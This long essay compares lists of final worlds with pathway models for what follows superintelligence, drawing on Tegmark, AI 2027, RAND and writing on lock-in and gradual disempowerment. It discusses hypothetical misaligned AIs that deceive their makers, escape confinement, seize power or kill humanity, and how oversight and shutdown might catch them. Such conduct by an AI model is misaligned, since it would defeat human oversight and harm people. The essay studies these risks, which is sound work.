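# Final Worlds and Branching Pathways: Two Ways to Describe What Follows Superintelligence

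## Two ways to describe the world after superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field of thought. Nobody has built it, but some forecasters expect it soon. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years of AI, called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The aftermath of superintelligence is the state of the world after somebody builds it, or after people have deliberately made sure that nobody does.

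Writers describe the world after superintelligence in two ways. Some list worlds that might result, such as one where an AI governs kindly or one where it has killed everyone. Others start from the present and trace how one situation turns into another, which shows what would have to happen for a given world to come about. The difference matters because anyone who hopes to reach one world and avoid another needs to know where the paths to them diverge.

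Nobody can study the aftermath of superintelligence because it hasn't happened yet, so planners write scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, a think tank founded by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, recommends them as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the lack of real ones. It also argues that analysts who stay with abstractions examine no details, because no particular set seems to deserve more attention than any other, even though a close look at a few arbitrary cases can be very instructive. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that if critics publish their disagreements with concrete predictions, everyone can check years later who was right.

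An invented future can also mislead people who take it seriously. The Hudson text replies that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that a critic who finds one unrealistic should fault that scenario rather than the method. This defense works for Kahn's purposes but is not much help to Kokotajlo and colleagues, who name predictive accuracy as their goal and so have to answer for their predictions. The Hudson text also concedes that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on". This is a problem for anyone writing about superintelligence, because the neglected possibilities probably outnumber the ones anyone has written down.

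### One entry and one fork

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described twelve aftermaths of superintelligence in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, condensed each to a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In one, "Enslaved God", people have confined a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth. Whether this does good or harm depends on the people in control. Anyone trying to bring this world about or prevent it would still have to work out who those people are and how they gained control.

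*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI models to speed up its own AI research. Its most capable model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company's oversight committee then has to vote on whether to slow down. The story has a different ending for each result of the vote, a "race" and a "slowdown".

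In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes how robots become plentiful and the misaligned AI then releases a bioweapon, kills all humans and launches self-copying probes into space. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a companion story from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recounts the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The American government centralizes computing power and brings in outsiders to oversee the company. OpenBrain switches to models that leave a readable trace of their reasoning, which lets people catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence serves a committee of company leaders and government officials, and the public eventually gets access to it.

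Without the story, the two final worlds would look like unrelated entries on a list. In one, AI has wiped people out. In the other, a small group of people directs a superintelligence, similar to "Enslaved God" except that this AI is on the committee's side and does not need to be confined. The reader would not learn that both worlds share the same past up to a single vote. That shared past, if it is right, is the most useful part of the story for a member of the committee.

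The fork depends on several claims: that the evidence against Agent-4 comes to light in time, that the committee has the power to act on it, and that a system so capable can still be shut down. Each is open to doubt, and the story as a whole is less likely than any one of them. But a sceptic can at least point to the claim that seems wrong. "Enslaved God" is much harder to argue with, because Conn's entry makes hardly any claims about how the world gets there.

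### States, transitions and conditional probability

Defining some terms makes the contrast exact. A state is a situation of the world described by a few chosen features, such as who controls the most capable AI. If control is the only feature, then a world where a company runs a superintelligence wisely and a world where it runs one cruelly are the same state. A transition is a change from one state to another, along with its cause or probability. Agent-4's shutdown is a transition from a state where a misaligned model is the most capable AI in the company to one where people are back in charge. A branch point is a moment, like the committee's vote, when events or choices can lead to different futures.

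An endpoint list describes a set of final worlds but not how each one comes about or ends. Conn's summary is an endpoint list. A pathway model shows the order of events and the changes from one situation to another. It can be prose, like *AI 2027*, or a diagram with boxes and arrows.

Much of the arithmetic in pathway models uses conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose the OpenBrain story could continue in ten equally likely ways (the numbers are made up). In four of them the committee votes to slow down, and in three of those four people keep control of AI. The probability that people keep control, given a slowdown, is then three in four, or 75%, because it counts only the four continuations with a slowdown. The probability of both a slowdown and continued control is only three in ten. In symbols, P(control | slowdown) = 0.3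 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The 30% is useful to a distant observer who wants to know how often the story ends with a slowdown and people in control. A committee member about to vote needs the 75%, along with the matching figure for a vote to race. But the 75% may not reflect the effect of the slowdown itself. If committees tend to slow down only where the evidence of danger is already plain, then people in the four continuations with a slowdown were better placed before anyone voted.

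Adding probabilities to a list of endpoints does not by itself make it a pathway. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes a computer method that the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, developed from the 1970s on. Users chose up to 24 factors that bore on a question and gave each factor two to four possible states by a target year, each with a starting probability. Experts then judged how far each state would raise or lower the chance of every other, and the program adjusted the probabilities and sorted the results into scenarios. Although the reasoning was conditional throughout, the output was a set of worlds at the target year, each with a likelihood but no order of events, so by the definitions above it was an endpoint list.

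### Films and photographs

Planners were divided over the two forms long before anyone wrote about OpenBrain. Millett begins the history in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where Kahn and his associates worked out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn used these to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some desirable and some not. In this work, "scenario" had its theatrical meaning, the outline of a plot.

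Kahn kept that meaning in *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous works of professional futurism. For Kahn and Wiener, a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where somebody has to make a decision. In the Hudson text, too, a long enough scenario gives the analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", and the analyst can then explore each branch in turn.

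The meaning of "scenario" changed when businesses adopted the method. Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell both went to Kahn for advice, and on Millett's account both came to use the word for alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Wilson's team produced four futures for the American consumer market by 1980. Wack's produced two for international oil to the year 2000, and Shell's work made corporate scenario planning famous. The endpoint list therefore has its own respectable history among people who had to make expensive decisions and found it useful.

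Kahn and Wiener used both forms. In a 1967 paper in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of *Daedalus*, they described a "Standard World", in which current trends continue without surprises, and eight variations on it. Some variations were more integrated than the standard, some more inward-looking, and some in greater disarray. They warned that only a "Procrustean theory", one that trims the facts to fit, would define even the next ten to fifteen years by a single theme of this kind. They expected themes to alternate or several to compete at once. For convenience they still assumed little fluctuation, which is easy to forget once the worlds have names.

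Their paper is also a warning to anyone who prefers stories. Kahn and Wiener asked what a projection without surprises would have looked like in 1900, and described a Western-dominated world full of optimism and faith in progress. By 1933 there had been a world war, five major dynasties had fallen and the Great Depression had set in. They thought that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 about the next 33 years would have foreseen most of what came. A careful story starting in 1900 would have gone wrong by about 1914, and everything after that point would have rested on the mistake.

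The clearest names for the two forms come from *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which sorts about 70 scenario studies by 14 characteristics. One of these, temporal nature, distinguishes "chain" scenarios from "snapshot" scenarios. The paper compares a chain to a film, which shows step by step how the world develops until it reaches a final condition. It compares a snapshot to a photograph, which shows only the final condition and leaves the reader to infer the processes behind it. Its example of chains is *Scenarios Europe 2010*, a set of five possible futures for Europe, and its example of snapshots is a Dutch management society's scenarios of leadership in the 21st century.

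A chain scenario can show how one event leads to another without showing where events might have gone differently. VISIONS, a project for the European Commission that van Notten and colleagues describe, produced three chain scenarios running 50 years ahead. The team presented possible breaks in trend, such as extreme climatic change or the failure of European integration, alongside the stories as prompts for the imagination, and critics found the selection somewhat arbitrary. *AI 2027* does have a branch point, because its authors went back and wrote a second ending.

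The two forms can also be combined. Van Notten and colleagues distinguish forecasting scenarios, which start from the present, from backcasting scenarios, in which writers choose a desirable future and then look for paths to it. A European transport project called POSSUM, for example, set sustainability goals for 2020 and built its scenarios from those goals.

The word "scenario" has never had a settled meaning. Hughes, in a review from Imperial College London, found that most classifications treat a scenario as a succession of events through time, though some also allow snapshots. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites a definition that covers the present state, possible and desirable future states, and the sequences of events that could lead from one to the other. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reports that scholars in the field admit to considerable confusion about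 what the word means. This is a good reason to ask whether any "scenario" for superintelligence describes a final world or a pathway.

Practitioners also disagree about assigning probabilities to scenarios, a dispute that bears directly on decisions. Kahn and Wack both refused to do it. The planners who followed Wack argued that a probability makes a conjecture look like a forecast, that the least likely scenario may be the one that most deserves attention, and that a team can usually agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. Millett favours assigning probabilities, and he has both experience and a stake in the question, having worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with Battelle's method. He observes that executives gravitate to the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to flatter the company's own culture. He argues that having to give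 a number makes people explain their judgement and lets them ask what would make the future they want more likely.

That last request asks how the world reaches its final state, which a bare list of final worlds can't show. This raises the questions of what else such a list leaves out, and whether pathway models are more useful for making decisions, given that each step they include adds another chance of error.

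## What a list of final worlds records and leaves out

To make an endpoint list, a writer picks a few features that distinguish one future from another, describes some combinations of those features as settled worlds, and asks which of the worlds people would want. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) starts with the features, which he presents as seven questions. Should superintelligence exist? Should humans survive, merge with machines or give way to them? Who should be in control? Should AIs be conscious? Should the future maximize good experiences, minimize suffering or let that sort itself out? Should life spread into space? Does civilization need a purpose that people today would sympathize with?

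Even with two answers per question there would be 128 combinations, but Tegmark describes twelve worlds. He says the list is not exhaustive and that he tried to cover the range from high technology to none, along with the main hopes and fears in the literature. Two of the questions, whether superintelligence exists and who is in charge, are enough to tell most of the twelve apart.

| World | Superintelligence | Who is in charge |
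|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Several | Whoever owns property, above all the AIs |
| Benevolent dictator | One | The AI, openly |
| Protector god | One | The AI, in hiding |
| Zookeeper | One | The AI, which keeps some humans around |
| Gatekeeper | One | People, except that the AI blocks any rival superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | One, in confinement | The people who hold it |
| Conquerors | One or more | The AIs, after killing all humans |
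| Descendants | Several | The AIs, after humans fade out contentedly |
| Egalitarian utopia | None yet | People, who have abolished property |
| 1984 | None, because of a ban | A worldwide surveillance state |
| Reversion | None, because people have forgotten how | People, living by farming and hunting |
| Self-destruction | None | Nobody |

Tegmark asks readers to write down their answers before reading the chapter and to check them again afterwards. He found no consensus among his friends and colleagues, and people who liked one of the worlds usually also found something in it that bothered them. A list of final worlds is good at drawing out this kind of disagreement because two people can argue about whether they would want a kind AI dictator without first agreeing on how likely one is or how it would come to power.

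### Longer lists and stricter ones

*60+ Possible Futures*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk has long been discussed, was partly inspired by Tegmark's scenarios. It sorts futures by whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and then by what happens to people. The author meant it partly as a list of futures to choose from and partly as a way to get readers to say how likely they think each one is.

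The entries overlap, so the list works better as a menu of possible worlds than for assigning probabilities. "Slow take-off AI" describes a speed, "Human retirement" an economy in which machines do all the work, and "Democratic AI" a way of making decisions. One world could fit all three, so a reader's percentages need not add up to 100. A commenter similarly complained that the post presents stereotypes as stable, and that the real future is more likely to be a mixture, with setbacks and close calls along the way.

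*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, also on LessWrong, reduces the overlap by asking a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone creates a superintelligence and whether an AI takes over. Some questions have explicit thresholds, so AI counts as centralized if ten companies or fewer control it. The answers lead to twelve outcomes, which the author ranks by personal preference. A world that never builds superintelligence comes third, ahead of one where a superintelligence answers only to the company or government that made it. The questions form a tree, but its branches mostly sort worlds by type and show very little about the events that led to them.

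In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025) list eight futures for policymakers, with names such as "Cold War 2" and "The AGI Coup". The futures come from a grid that combines two ways AGI could be developed, led by one actor or by several, with four outcomes. AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The team tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose them for how much they would change the world, regardless of how likely they were.

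This list is closer to a pathway model than the two LessWrong posts are. Each scenario gives a short story and then the assumptions behind it. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", American companies keep their lead, allies cooperate to keep advanced chips from rivals, and developers manage to make AGI reliable. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether a technical lead would bring the geopolitical advantage this story requires. They also warn of a dependence between their two features that a grid cannot show, since political decisions during the development of AGI can change how many actors are in the race.

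### Missing arrows

Conn's twelve sentences leave out how "Egalitarian Utopia" and "Gatekeeper" are connected. In Tegmark's chapter, the gatekeeper follows the utopia as a remedy, because a society that shares everything and has no superintelligence may sooner or later build one. A government minister using only Conn's list to decide which world to steer towards might pick one of the two, not knowing that she could have both and that the utopia may not hold without the gatekeeper.

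Timing matters too, because some final worlds are possible only for a limited time. A surveillance state can prevent superintelligence only if it is in place before anyone builds it. Tegmark thinks humanity is well on the way to having the infrastructure for such a state, and that its founders might eventually need to do little more than switch it on. Timing is easy to leave out, though. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of interactive charts, places 26 outcomes on one chart by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. It shows the speed of AI progress on a separate chart, although Globaia calls speed the variable that decides whether people can correct their mistakes or only regret them.

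The list also leaves out the odds of moving from one world to another. Tegmark gives one such figure in passing, since he thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand if people carry on as they are. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one war within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. A planner could learn more about any world that keeps today's arsenals and habits from that number than from a description of daily life there. When a commenter on *Ranking the endgames of AI development* asked what might move humanity from one outcome to another, the author agreed that working out how to shift probability between outcomes would be a good next step.

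The minister also wouldn't learn who has to act, or when. In Conn's "Libertarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds that run on computers) and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights. In Tegmark's fuller version, some zones remain entirely human because groups of people banded together early on and banned the sale of property there to non-humans. The AIs later become so rich and advanced that nobody else can challenge them. People who waited until then to organize would presumably have had much less to bargain with.

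Finally, the list does not show whether people could reverse an outcome once it arrived. Globaia claims that the bad outcomes are the ones nobody can reverse. This may be true, but neither of the chart's axes measures reversibility. Two tyrannies could sit at the same point, equally miserable and equally far from human control, and one might collapse in ten years while the other lasted permanently. People with less control would probably find it harder to reverse anything, but how much harder depends on facts the chart does not contain.

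Tegmark's own chapter contains most of the detail that the minister lacks, so the complaint applies much more to the list than to the book. Several of his worlds grow out of the book's opening story, in which a team called the Omegas builds an AI called Prometheus. If the Omegas keep Prometheus confined, the result is the enslaved god. If they work out how to make it want a flourishing human society and then hand over control, it can become the benevolent dictator, or the protector god if it hides and erases people's knowledge of it. Tegmark also describes how one world might turn into another. Rival owners of confined AIs could fight a war that leaves a single enslaved god, or the weaker side could cut corners and let its AI escape. He thinks several of the worlds would probably not last.

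The list and the chapter differ most on "Reversion". In one sentence, Conn describes humanity avoiding superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. In the chapter, the Omegas have already taken over the world. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots controlled by Prometheus raze the cities, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus itself. Someone choosing this world from the list would not know about the pandemic.

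Even so, the chapter is not a pathway model. Tegmark grants that many of the scenarios lack detail. He gives almost no probabilities for the changes he describes, and he never collects these changes in one place to show which worlds are close to the present and which lead to others. He closes by asking readers which worlds appeal to them and which humanity should try hard to avoid.

### Ends and periods of waiting

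Some worlds on an endpoint list look temporary, even though the list presents them all as final. One way to tell is to ask what keeps a world stable and what would happen if that failed.

In "1984", a human-run surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the official records. Tegmark imagines the state lasting for many millennia because it has no leader to overthrow and its citizens keep one another in check. If it did fall, people could rediscover the idea and start building again. The state only postpones superintelligence, so this world is final only over a limited period, which for Tegmark is the next 10,000 years. He presents "Reversion" more openly as a delay, one that gives humanity a little over a thousand years.

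The gatekeeper world is a harder case because a superintelligence maintains it. If its makers gave the gatekeeper the right goal, and it keeps that goal as it improves itself, nobody will ever build a rival. But the gatekeeper fixes only that one feature of the world. Tegmark describes it as indifferent to whatever else people do, even if they cause great suffering or drive themselves extinct. People could share their property for a century, then live under a tyrant, then destroy themselves. Someone whose main fear is a hostile superintelligence could reasonably call this world final, but the people living there would still have most of their history ahead of them.

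Pavel and colleagues face the same difficulty. The last column of their grid covers futures in which AGI development halts or is significantly delayed, and a delay is not an end. One of its two scenarios is a war. In the other, "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to a summary in Geopolitic.ro (2025). Governments that stopped because of an accident might resume once they thought they could prevent another. Pavel and colleagues call all four columns "geopolitical end states", but the other three are no more final, because each describes a gain or loss of national power compared with the time before AGI, which is a change between two dates.

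The same question came up in the comments on *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, which acknowledges making the "rather large assumption that the future stays relatively stationary". It gives two reasons for the assumption: scientific progress probably has an upper limit, and a ruling superintelligence with stable values would make the conditions people live in more stable. A commenter objected that one of the twelve outcomes, "Major Catastrophe", is an event, after which humanity might recover or decline further. The author agreed that it was an outlier, and said the outcomes were meant to dominate the next few centuries or perhaps a millennium, but not necessarily to last forever.

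Extinction is the clearest case of a true end. It is an absorbing state, one the world never leaves after entering it, because nobody remains who could undo it. "Self-Destruction" is the plainest example. In "Conquerors" and "Descendants," human history is over but the AIs live on. They might build an admirable civilization or make paper clips forever, and other changes could continue for billions of years. An AI might re-create people one day, though humans would have no say in it.

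*Ranking the endgames of AI development* counts a world under "Everyone dies" if the population falls by more than 99.9% in the century after an AI takeover. With about eight billion people alive today, that could leave nearly eight million survivors, although the author expects their numbers to keep falling in most such worlds. Tegmark argues that killing everyone is far worse than killing nearly everyone, because killing the last tenth of humanity also prevents the lives of all the descendants they might have had, possibly over billions of years and on other planets. On this view, extinction is terrible largely because it cuts off every other future, and a description of the empty world does not show how many futures were possible.

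### The same world by two routes

Two worlds could each have a benevolent AI ruler that came to power differently. In one, people chose the AI in a worldwide vote. In the other, the AI's makers imposed it by force. Centuries later, the two worlds could match in every detail, with the same laws, comforts and share of contented people. If each AI had erased the records, everyone in both worlds could even believe the same story about how its rule began. Conn's list has one entry for both worlds, "Benevolent Dictator", which leaves open whether one is more just than the other.

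In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew a distinction that applies here. Under end-state principles, whether a distribution of goods is just depends on its present structure, such as how equal it is. Under historical principles, it also depends on how the distribution came about. Nozick held a historical view of property, on which people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from someone entitled to it, whatever pattern results. He gave the example that to judge whether it is just for certain people to be in prison, we need to know what they did as well as their present circumstances.

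Nozick was writing about property, but the distinction also applies to power. The two worlds are equally just under an end-state principle but not under a historical one, because the makers of the conquered world wronged the people they robbed or killed, and contentment and forgetting do not cancel that wrong. Nozick's theory includes a principle for rectifying past injustices, but the citizens of the conquered world could not apply it because they don't know about the injustice.

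Nozick would probably not have been satisfied with the elected world either. He put the rights of individuals ahead of the wishes of majorities, and a vote binds the people who lost it as well as everyone born afterwards. Somebody who takes the historical view seriously would want to know how the ruler gained power, and also whether the minority and later generations had a way to opt out.

History can matter even to people who reject Nozick, because it is evidence of things hidden in the present. A ruler that took power by force may use force again if people try to remove it, and its citizens may be unable to see this while life is good. Tegmark has a similar worry about "Descendants", where the lovable robot children might only be playing along until the last humans die. But if the two rulers have exactly the same aims and would behave the same way under any challenge, their histories are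 not evidence of any hidden difference, and only a historical principle gives a reason to judge the worlds differently.

A defender of endpoint lists can reply that the entries can include history, so an elected benevolent dictator and a conquering one can be listed separately. Tegmark's list already does something like this. It has separate entries for "Conquerors" and "Descendants," although he says they hardly differ over the billions of years after humans are gone and the only difference is how the last human generations fare.

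The reply is logically correct, since a writer can turn any fact about the past into a feature of the present state. But adding just three yes-or-no facts about the past could turn twelve worlds into 96, and choosing the three would require some view about which parts of history matter. A defender who adds history for moral reasons has also accepted Nozick's main point, that the present structure of a world does not determine whether it is just.

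The longer list would let people judge the two worlds separately, but it would help the minister much less. She would learn from the new entry that people had elected their AI ruler, but she would still need to know when they could hold such a vote, who could call it, and what the AI's makers would do if they lost.

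## Whether final worlds would last: drift, reversal and lock-in

A supposedly final world can last, drift or be overturned. It lasts if its defining features stay the same, whatever else changes. It drifts if many small changes move it away from those features without anybody deciding on the overall change. An event such as a war, a coup or an AI's escape overturns it if the event ends that world on an identifiable day. Some of these events are reversals, which return the world to an earlier state, as when a government lifts its ban on superintelligence and companies go back to building it.

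Whether a final world counts as lasting depends on which features define it. In Tegmark's gatekeeper scenario, for example, the AI could keep blocking rival superintelligences while the way people govern themselves gradually changed.

### The arithmetic of loss

Suppose a world has a 1% chance of ending in each decade, however old it is. Its chance of lasting n decades is then 0.99^n, which falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 decades (690 years). If the chance of ending is 10% per decade, its chance of lasting falls to one half after about 6.6 decades, which is less than many human lifetimes.

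| Chance of ending per decade | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 years | 0.003% | practically none |
| 1% | 690 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 69,000 years | 99% | 90% |

A world with a constant risk of ending, however small, will eventually end. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk must be about seven in a million per decade, and few people would claim to know that any society is that safe. A world can last indefinitely only if its risk keeps falling.

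*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the leaders of a world government could extend their hold on power indefinitely. They entrench themselves well enough to stay in power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

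If, for illustration, the government has a 10% chance of falling in each stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, which take 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a steady 10% chance of falling per decade, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 10^46. Even with a 10% chance per stage, the government eventually falls, because 0.9^k shrinks towards zero as the number of stages k grows. But if the chance of falling also halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving every stage is about 81%. In general, a world has some chance of lasting forever only if its chances of ending in each future period add up to a finite total.

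### How a world could become locked in

Lock-in is the fixing of some feature of the world, such as its rulers or values, for a very long time. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as a change in which a feature's long-run future goes from uncertain to having far fewer outcomes with any serious probability. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which locked-in features are almost impossible to change, because it is often unclear whose ability to change them should count. MacAskill gives a similar reason. A ruler who could reform his regime on any day but never wants to has locked it in for practical purposes.

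A world can drift away from its description on a list of endpoints even after the broad direction of history is locked in. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country won would still affect how well the long-term future goes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four main premises, each of which rules out a cause of past regimes' collapse.

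An institution must be able to preserve its goal as information. Writing does this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind, such as an AI or a detailed emulation of a human brain, could answer new questions. Copies protect the stored data from random damage. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent. The institution would therefore spread its copies across the Earth, and later across space, so that no single earthquake or meteor could hit them all.

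The institution also needs staff who keep pursuing the goal. Human officials have their own ambitions and eventually die, but an institution with AGI could fill every important post with copies of a system that shares its goal. These systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what they want, as it does with people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting the systems often, putting the same question to several copies and going with the majority answer, and starting up an unaltered copy of the original for each hard case. The institution could also forbid unsettling philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress if it considered the risk of drift serious enough.

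The third premise is that a dominant institution could enforce its rules. Past regimes have fallen because soldiers changed sides or stood by, which loyal AI soldiers would not do. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that price to fall and the economy to grow so much that assigning an AI to watch each person would take up a small fraction of output. They suspect far less surveillance would be enough, since a dominant institution mainly has to control weapons and unauthorized space travel.

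Finally, a lasting institution must have no outside rival strong enough to intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. The argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which leaves alien civilizations as the main rivals. Natural disasters are a lesser threat. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, and by the formula above, a world that faced only this risk would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a civilization of AIs to do better, because biological pandemics would not affect it and it could run on stored energy through years without sunlight.

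They are least sure that the AIs' goals would stay fixed. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. A majority vote among copies removes only random errors, and copies of one mind that meet the same misleading argument may all make the same mistake. An untouched copy is only a partial safeguard, because it has to learn about the new situation before judging it, and what it learns could mislead it too.

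The argument depends even more on the premise about rivals. It gives good reasons to think that a dominant institution could remain dominant, but much less reason to expect one to arise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that they are arguing about feasibility. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution that its founders could not later change, and that institutions which keep reflecting on ethics might all end up behaving in much the same way, making their starting points matter little.

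MacAskill argues that the effects of what people do today could last, even setting extinction aside, because the causes of past change may disappear. Almost every regime and creed has changed beyond recognition, which seems to support the opposing view that such effects fade over a long enough time. But those changes came about because people died, failed to pass on their values intact, met rivals and were surprised by inventions, and advanced technology could put an end to each of these. History could then settle after a long period of unpredictable change, as a roulette ball settles in a slot.

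One of MacAskill's examples is Stalin in the 1950s with the means to copy his own mind. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. A later dictator might not need surveillance, because he could have citizens designed to approve of him. MacAskill thinks that people in power would have strong motives to start moving in this direction, including protection from new weapons and the prospect of enjoying their position for a very long life. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

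Some evidence counts against the part of this argument that rests on immortality. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Dictators apparently lose power for so many other reasons that removing ageing alone helps little. Lock-in requires removing nearly all of these causes within a fairly short time, which is why both arguments depend on AGI changing everything at once.

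Another worry is that the future could become locked in without anyone knowing how to lock in a good one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds MacAskill's arguments "surprisingly robust" but suspects that many of the actions he proposes would not have the desired effect, or any effect. If a dictator seized power and kept it for a million years, his coup would have had lasting consequences, but someone living a century earlier might still have been unable to work out which law would have prevented it.

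MacAskill also suggests that human extinction might not permanently end civilization. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50% if nobody on Earth did.

### Drift that nobody decides on

Drift can happen without anyone wanting the result, whereas lock-in, as these arguments describe it, usually involves someone trying to keep power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control of its own civilization through ordinary decisions to use AI, with no sudden jump in capability and no AI plotting to take over. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function, and that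 this reason disappears once AI can do the work.

Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and household spending accounts for about 70%. Firms sell people what they want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Each firm has an incentive to replace workers with cheaper AI and to let AI make decisions, since competitors that do so will overtake it if it doesn't. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. In that case, wages would be a misleading sign of whether people were losing their place in the economy, because they would be rising when there was most time to act.

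Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AIs also write, recommend and respond to cultural works, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and systems from other companies could easily fall into the same behaviour. The harm was small, but machines were reproducing a pattern that no person had designed.

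Kulveit and colleagues trace much of the development of public education and political rights to states' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't rely on their taxes. A state that taxed AI companies, policed with AI and drafted its laws with AI would have even less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to word them.

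Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the problem between them. If the state taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living. They would lose the leverage that paying taxes gave them, and the state would gain leverage over them. Companies that profit from replacing people could meanwhile spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion.

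No single event marks the change, because each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it. Growth may be fast, crime may fall, and every AI system may be doing what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. A society might move from the first to the second over decades without ever voting on it.

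In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a related path with a different ending. She contrasts "decisive" risks, which involve a single decisive event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Ord holds that an existential catastrophe is by its nature decisive. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative story, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and people no longer trust their governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, countries are too divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

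The blackout can be dated, but it explains little by itself, since a healthier society might have repaired the grids and recovered. As society weakens, the chance that the world ends in any given decade rises. If that chance starts at 1% and doubles every decade, the world has slightly less than an even chance of surviving six decades. At a steady 1%, its chance of survival would take 69 decades to fall that low, though the two worlds would look equally safe during the first decade.

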